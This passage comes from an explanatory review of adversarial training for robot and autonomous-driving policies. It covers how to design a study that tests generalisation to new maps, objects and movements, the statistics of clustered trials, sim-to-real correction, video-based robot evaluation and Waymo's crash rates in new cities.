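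UniAD hit stationary obstacles less often but had slightly more head-on and side collisions. In open-loop tests on 20 new dangerous scenes, however, the share of its three-second plans that ended in a collision had fallen from 9.6% to 3.6%. Xie and colleagues also found in their experiments with RiskStage that open-loop gains can disappear once the planner actually drives. Theocharous and colleagues suggest that SparseDrive benefited more because its new path shapes gave it ready-made escape routes, but they did not test this by giving UniAD similar path shapes.

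SparseDrive's improvement came with worse performance in ordinary driving. On standard recorded scenes, its planned position three seconds ahead was 1.62 metres from the human driver's, up from 0.95 metres. Collisions in its three-second plans were still rare, but rose from 0.23% to 0.34%.

### Trajectories from a learned adversary

*CriticalScenes* fixes its dangerous paths before training begins, whereas ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, keeps changing them as the robot improves. Simulating every proposed path would take too long, so ADV-0 estimates the robot's return on each path by comparing the path with the robot's most recent drives through the same scene.

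The estimate ignores how the robot would react to a new path, so it can misjudge which path is worst. The robot does react during training, when it drives against the chosen path in the full simulator.

This kind of adversary did help with trajectories it had not generated. In the tests on dangerous real scenes described earlier, policies trained with ADV-0 had fewer near misses than policies trained on recorded traffic alone. Nie and colleagues' SAGE policy completed more of its route than any other policy on all three sets of adversarial scenarios, including the two from other generators, so it didn't avoid collisions simply by stopping. It also had the best overall results in ordinary recorded traffic. Outside driving, the four-legged robot that trained against several evaders also caught nearly all targets that moved along curving paths no evader had produced.

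### Where the evidence is strongest

The evidence that adversarial training helps is strongest for new trajectories. Studies of cars and legged robots have compared it with training without an adversary, testing both on movements the adversary didn't generate. The gains are moderate, and most tests were in simulation. The driving tests also used roads from the same recorded datasets as the training.

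The main evidence that the gains carry over to new object types is DRAGEN's grasping experiment, which compared its adversary with random shapes and included a real arm. RALLY tested its adversary with better controls, but those tests used familiar tasks under changed conditions. Its results with new objects came from cooperation, not from the adversary.

The evidence is weakest for new maps. Training against an adversary has improved performance on unfamiliar grid mazes. The warehouse and city maps look much more like real sites, but no policy tested on them was trained against an adversary, so those tests don't show whether adversarial training helps. Adversaries can also perform poorly when the map changes, as Qin and colleagues' adversary did on a much larger grid.

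This order largely reflects what the adversaries could change. In driving studies, the adversary usually controls another vehicle's path, so the robot trains on many trajectories but no wider a range of roads or road users. A developer whose robot will work in unfamiliar buildings would probably gain more from an adversary that changes the layout than from a more skilful opponent in the same few rooms.

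## What evidence would show that generalisation holds

None of the experiments described so far compares adversarial training with well-matched alternatives across new buildings, new object types and new movements. A study that did so could take most of its parts from existing work. For example, researchers could train a policy in simulation to drive a robot around warehouses, then test it on real machines.

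### What to keep out of training

Before training, the researchers would divide the warehouses, object types and kinds of movement into training and test sets. For example, the training scenes might contain no dollies and no vehicles that reverse. This gives eight test conditions, one for each combination of familiar or new map, object type and trajectory.

Testing one change at a time shows which change causes a failure. Tests that combine changes are also needed because the losses may not add up. Suppose success falls from 95% to 90% in new warehouses and to 88% with dollies. If the losses added up, success with dollies in new warehouses would be 83%. A result of 60% would mean that each kind of novelty makes the other harder to handle, which separate tests would miss.

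*Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) proposes a similar split into new objects, new environments, new tasks, and new combinations of task and environment. *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026) applies this kind of test to a policy for a prosthetic hand. Raising the number of training rooms from two to eight increased the success rate in new rooms from 44.2% to 57.4%. Adding objects and rooms together produced larger gains than adding either alone, so variety in one does not seem to replace variety in the other.

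The researchers also need a third set of warehouses for choosing training settings. PAIRED's settings were chosen using mazes that resembled the test mazes, which can make a method look better at generalising than it is.

### Four ways of training

The study would compare policies trained with no adversary, with domain randomisation, with one adversary and with several. Every policy would have the same network architecture, learning algorithm and number of training steps. The team would train each kind several times from different random starts, because a single run may do well by chance.

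The four methods should also use equal numbers of scenarios, or improvements due to variety may be attributed to the adversary. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), a simulation of household kitchens, robots trained without an adversary on 5, 25 and 2,500 kitchen scenes succeeded in 29.6%, 39.6% and 44.7% of attempts in new kitchens. If an adversary acts at every time step, hardly any two episodes are the same, so the team would match the number of maps and starting arrangements instead.

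The random generator and the adversaries should be able to change the same things by the same amounts. Otherwise, the study would partly compare the limits the designer chose for each. The policies trained with no adversary would practise on the unaltered scenes.

Giving each robot the same number of training steps doesn't account for the computation used to train the adversary. A developer with limited computation could use that share to train the robot on more random scenarios instead, so the study should also report the total computation for each method. An extra group trained by domain randomisation with the same total computation would show whether training an adversary is the better use of it.

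The benefit of adversarial training generalises only if, in new conditions, the policy still outperforms one trained without an adversary. Suppose adversarial training raises the success rate from 85% to 92% in familiar warehouses, but policies trained with and without an adversary both score 75% in new ones. In that case, adversarial training helped only in warehouses like those used for training.

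### New adversaries against the finished policy

After training, the researchers would freeze each robot policy and train new adversaries to defeat it, some of them in the held-out warehouses. A cross-play test against existing adversaries takes less compute, but those adversaries were trained to exploit other policies, whereas a new adversary can find the weaknesses of the policy being tested. For example, the gameplay filter for four-legged robots failed in almost every simulated game against an adversary trained on that filter.

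A high score in this test could also mean that the new adversary learned badly. Each policy should face several new adversaries, trained from different random starts with equal amounts of practice, and the researchers should report the strongest attack. Policies trained without an adversary need the same test, which the RACER experiments lacked. The researchers should also count avoidable failures separately, so that an adversary gets no credit for blocking the only exit.

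For every condition, the study would report performance without disturbances, average performance under disturbances, and CVaR (the average over the worst cases). The first figure is needed to detect a robot that is overcautious, and CVaR is needed to detect one that almost always fails in a few places despite a good average.

### Why the number of maps matters more than the number of runs

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 test runs. If every run is independent, the 95% margin of error is

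1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 1.9 percentage points

If the 1,000 runs consist of 50 on each of 20 maps, results from the same map tend to agree because those runs share narrow aisles and blind corners. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by the language model GPT-6, found this problem in a set of 42 tasks. On some tasks the model succeeded in certain layouts but not others, so a single near miss could change a task's score by 50 points out of 100.

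The within-map correlation ρ measures this agreement. It is 0 if the map makes no difference and 1 if every run on a map has the same result. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which deals with human ratings of AI models, gives the standard formula for how such a correlation inflates the variance of an average. It implies that

equivalent independent runs = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of runs and m is the number on each map. With ρ = 0.2, the 1,000 runs are worth

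1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 93

and the margin of error is about 6 points. A correlation of 0.2 is not extreme. With an average of 90%, it means that the success rates of individual maps typically differ from the average by about 13 points.

The table applies the same formula to other ways of dividing the runs.

| Maps | Runs per map | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
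| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 93 | ±6.1 points |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 99 | ±5.9 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 556 | ±2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±1.9 points |

Doing ten times as many runs on the same 20 maps hardly reduces the margin, because 20 maps can never provide more information than 20 / 0.2 = 100 independent runs. Spreading the original 1,000 runs over 200 maps cuts the margin by more than half.

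The true correlation is unknown before the study, so the team has to estimate it from the results, and that estimate is unreliable with few maps. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, gives a similar warning about tests in which a robot does several jobs in a row. Each job starts from whatever state the last one left, so any analysis should either count the whole run as one observation or correct for the dependence between jobs, though such corrections can be unreliable with few runs.

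The same reasoning applies to object types. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviewed 113 methods for controlling robot hands. Of the 40 papers that stated how many unseen objects they used, half used ten or fewer. Abuelsamen calculates that a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 93 objects, while 20 objects with five trials each give a margin of about 20 points. For a claim about new categories, such as dollies, the number of categories tested matters more than the number of objects in each.

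Testing on more maps can't make up for too few training runs when comparing training methods. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, suggests that when results vary mostly between sites, testing more sites may be more useful than training from more random starts. This applies to a developer who wants to know how one finished policy will perform. A claim that one training method is better than another also needs several policies per method, because testing a single policy on more maps can't show whether its training run was lucky.

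### How many tests are enough

Small samples are common in robotics. In Abuelsamen's survey, the most common number of real-world trials per result was ten. With ten trials, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time, according to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark. *RoboLab* recommends running a task at least 100 times before drawing conclusions about it, which reduces the margin to about 10 points.

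By a standard calculation, an evaluation needs about 356 independent trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. Testing both policies from the same starting positions on the same maps can reduce the number of trials needed, because a difficult map then affects both. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to distinguish 50% from 70%, compared with 93 unmatched trials of each policy. The figure of 57 assumes that one policy succeeds and the other fails in 30% of the pairs. If their results differ more often, more pairs are needed.

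A perfect record also leaves room for doubt. If a robot fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 300 independent trials, the failure rate could still be about 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

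The rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure, can be badly misleading when many trials share a map. After 1,000 successful runs on 20 maps, it gives a bound of 0.3%. But if 14% of all warehouses contain a layout that reliably makes the robot fail, there is still about a 5% chance that 20 randomly chosen warehouses include none with such a layout (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

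Researchers can save trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but only with a test designed for it. If they use an ordinary test and check it after every trial, they get many more chances to mistake luck for a real difference. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduce a method called N-SCORE that allows for this. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each pair of trials by

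1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores, and ξ is a number that the method sets from earlier trials. All three are between 0 and 1. The researchers declare the new policy better if the evidence score reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, the evidence score does not grow on average, and the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the new policy scores 0.8 in every trial and the old one 0.5, with ξ fixed at 0.5, each pair of trials multiplies the evidence score by 1.15 and the test ends after 22 pairs.

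The scores can include partial success, such as completing half a route. In tests on existing robot data, Snyder and colleagues' method needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard methods that fix the number in advance. It assumes that trials are independent, so in the warehouse study, each policy's average score on one map could count as a single trial, even if it comes from 50 runs.

### From simulation to hardware

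A simulator can supply hundreds of maps, but its scores may be badly wrong. Abuelsamen cites a robot arm policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts at a task and 47 of 50 real ones. If the researchers had tested only in simulation, they would have rejected a policy that worked.

One remedy is to repeat some of the simulated tests on a real robot and measure the error:

estimate = simulated average + average of (real result − simulated result)

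Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated scenes. A team recreates 100 of those scenes with a real robot, and the policy succeeds in 60 of them, compared with 78 of the same 100 in simulation. The simulator overestimated success by 18 percentage points on these scenes, so the corrected estimate of real-world success is 80% − 18% = 62%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) develops this approach and calculates a margin of error that remains valid with few real tests. Abuelsamen reports that the approach saves up to a quarter of the hardware trials if the real and simulated results agree closely, and none if they are unrelated.

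The correction applies only to places like those where the team measured it. If all 100 real tests take place in one laboratory, they provide little evidence about the simulator's error in a warehouse with shiny floors. The hardware tests therefore also need many sites. *RoboArena* (2025) is a practical model. Several institutions test policies on their own robots and vary the lighting, camera positions and objects. Scenes from one institution may still resemble one another, so the number of institutions matters as well as the number of scenes.

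Running all four training methods in all eight conditions on hardware would be expensive. A reasonable compromise is to run the full comparison in simulation, then test only the best adversarial method and domain randomisation at real sites. The testers should write down what counts as success beforehand and should not know which policy is running.

### An early test with model cars

*Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues, 2019) reports an early comparison of this kind on hardware. In a 1:25 scale model city, two groups of cars approached a roundabout. A learned policy controlled the leading car in each group, and a standard model of human driving controlled the others. The learned policy slowed one group so the other could pass.

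They trained seven policies in simulation and transferred them without further training. One had no added noise. Three had Gaussian noise added to their observations, actions or both, and three had an adversary that altered those signals instead. The table shows results from the model city.

| Training | Average travel time | Trials | Crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No learned policy | 23.6 s | 47 | 0 |
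| No noise | 22.8 s | 32 | 0 |
| Random noise in observations | 23.0 s | 18 | 0 |
| Random noise in actions | 23.1 s | 37 | 0 |
| Random noise in both | 25.8 s | 26 | 0 |
| Adversary alters observations | 21.4 s | 26 | 10 |
| Adversary alters actions | 22.1 s | 23 | 0 |
| Adversary alters both | 22.1 s | 29 | 0 |

Chalaki and colleagues conclude that adversarial training transferred considerably better than Gaussian noise, and all three adversarially trained policies had shorter travel times. But the fastest one accelerated hard and crashed ten times in 26 trials, so choosing a policy by average travel time alone would have selected the most dangerous one. The policy trained without noise was also faster than all three trained with random noise, so comparing the adversary only with random noise makes the benefit of adversarial training look larger.

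The two kinds of noise also differed in strength. Random noise changed the cars' acceleration with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the adversary could change it by at most 0.1. This may explain why the policies trained with random noise drove more slowly. Each method produced only one policy. The one trained against the adversary that altered both signals had no crashes in 29 trials, but its true crash rate could still be about 10%. The cars also drove on the same roundabout they had trained on, so the experiment tested transfer from simulation to hardware but not to a new map.

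### Testing robots in generated video

Building a realistic simulation of every new object is slow. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, December 2025) instead tests robot policies inside a video generator. The team trained Veo 2, a model that normally makes video from text, on recordings of robots. Given a picture of the scene and the robot's planned movements, the trained model generates what the robot's four cameras would record. The policy chooses its next movements from the generated images, so the test is closed-loop.

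The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. It first evaluated eight versions of one policy on five familiar tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Predictions from the generated videos ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

To test new conditions, the team altered the starting picture with an image editor and recreated the changes on real tables. The four kinds of change were a coloured cloth as the background, a small unfamiliar toy nearby, a large unfamiliar toy nearby, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce success the least, the background more, and the new object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success across these conditions was 0.86, which is high but could be partly due to chance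 because there were so few conditions.

The team also compared five versions of the policy within each kind of change. Predictions followed real performance most closely for backgrounds and nearby toys. They separated the versions less well when the robot had to handle a new object, because every version did badly. The test most relevant to new object types was therefore the least informative. The videos helped explain the failures, since the robot often reached for a familiar object instead of the one named in the instruction. For example, it reached for a banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

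The team also used the simulator for predictive red teaming in edited scenes that contained hazards. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still on the keyboard. The real robot did the same in trials with props. These examples confirm that the simulator can find real dangers, but they don't show how many it misses.

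Generated video could make the object tests in the warehouse study much cheaper, but it can't yet replace real trials. The generated episodes lasted only eight seconds, people had to score them, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. An adversary searching for failures in such a simulator might learn to exploit these errors. The policies had all learned from human demonstrations, and versions of one policy may be easier to rank than policies trained by different methods. The robot also stayed at a table, so the results don't show whether policies generalise to new maps.

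### What robotaxis in new cities can show

Robotaxi fleets provide far more real-world driving than any experiment. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, the newest of the four cities, it was 4% higher, but the sample there was small.

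Waymo's more recent figures cover 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The table shows crashes that caused any reported injury, per million miles.

| City | Miles driven | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
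| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Austin and Atlanta are the two newer cities. Waymo's crash rate in Austin is the lowest of the five cities, and its rate in Atlanta is slightly lower than in Los Angeles. This is good evidence that the whole service can work in a new city. The raw rates are more useful here than the percentage reductions, which also depend on how often local human drivers crash. For example, the percentage reduction is larger in Atlanta than in Phoenix, even though Waymo's cars had more injury crashes per mile in Atlanta.

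The samples from the newest cities are still small. Atlanta's rate is based on about seven crashes. Neither Austin nor Atlanta had a crash with a serious injury, but the 3/n rule also works for miles, so Atlanta's true rate could be as high as 3 / 8.6 million, or 0.35 per million miles. The human rate there is 0.22, so Atlanta's record alone can't show that Waymo causes fewer serious injuries.

Waymo shows crash figures only for cities with enough miles for a statistical comparison, which leaves out the places where its cars have the least experience. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service had reached 14 cities by September 2026. One of the latest is Denver, which has snowy winters, whereas Waymo says the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026)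 describes cars in new cities meeting situations they can't handle. A car that stops safely and cannot continue would not appear in the crash figures.

IIHS warns that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. To measure how well a driving system generalises, a regulator would need data on crashes, miles and requests for human help in every city from the first day of service.

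Even complete fleet data would not show whether adversarial training caused the result. Waymo's figures compare its cars with human drivers, not with similar cars trained another way. The figures also combine many software versions, and the cars can get information from remote staff in difficult situations. A company can also prepare its system for a city before opening there, so success in a new city isn't necessarily zero-shot.

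A company could isolate the effect of training by randomly assigning cars in the same cities to two versions of the software that differ only in how they were trained. But injury crashes are so rare that the experiment would require a lot of driving. At Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the company would need about 530 million miles with each version for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. That is almost twice the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. Detecting a halving of the rate would still take about 70 million miles with each version.
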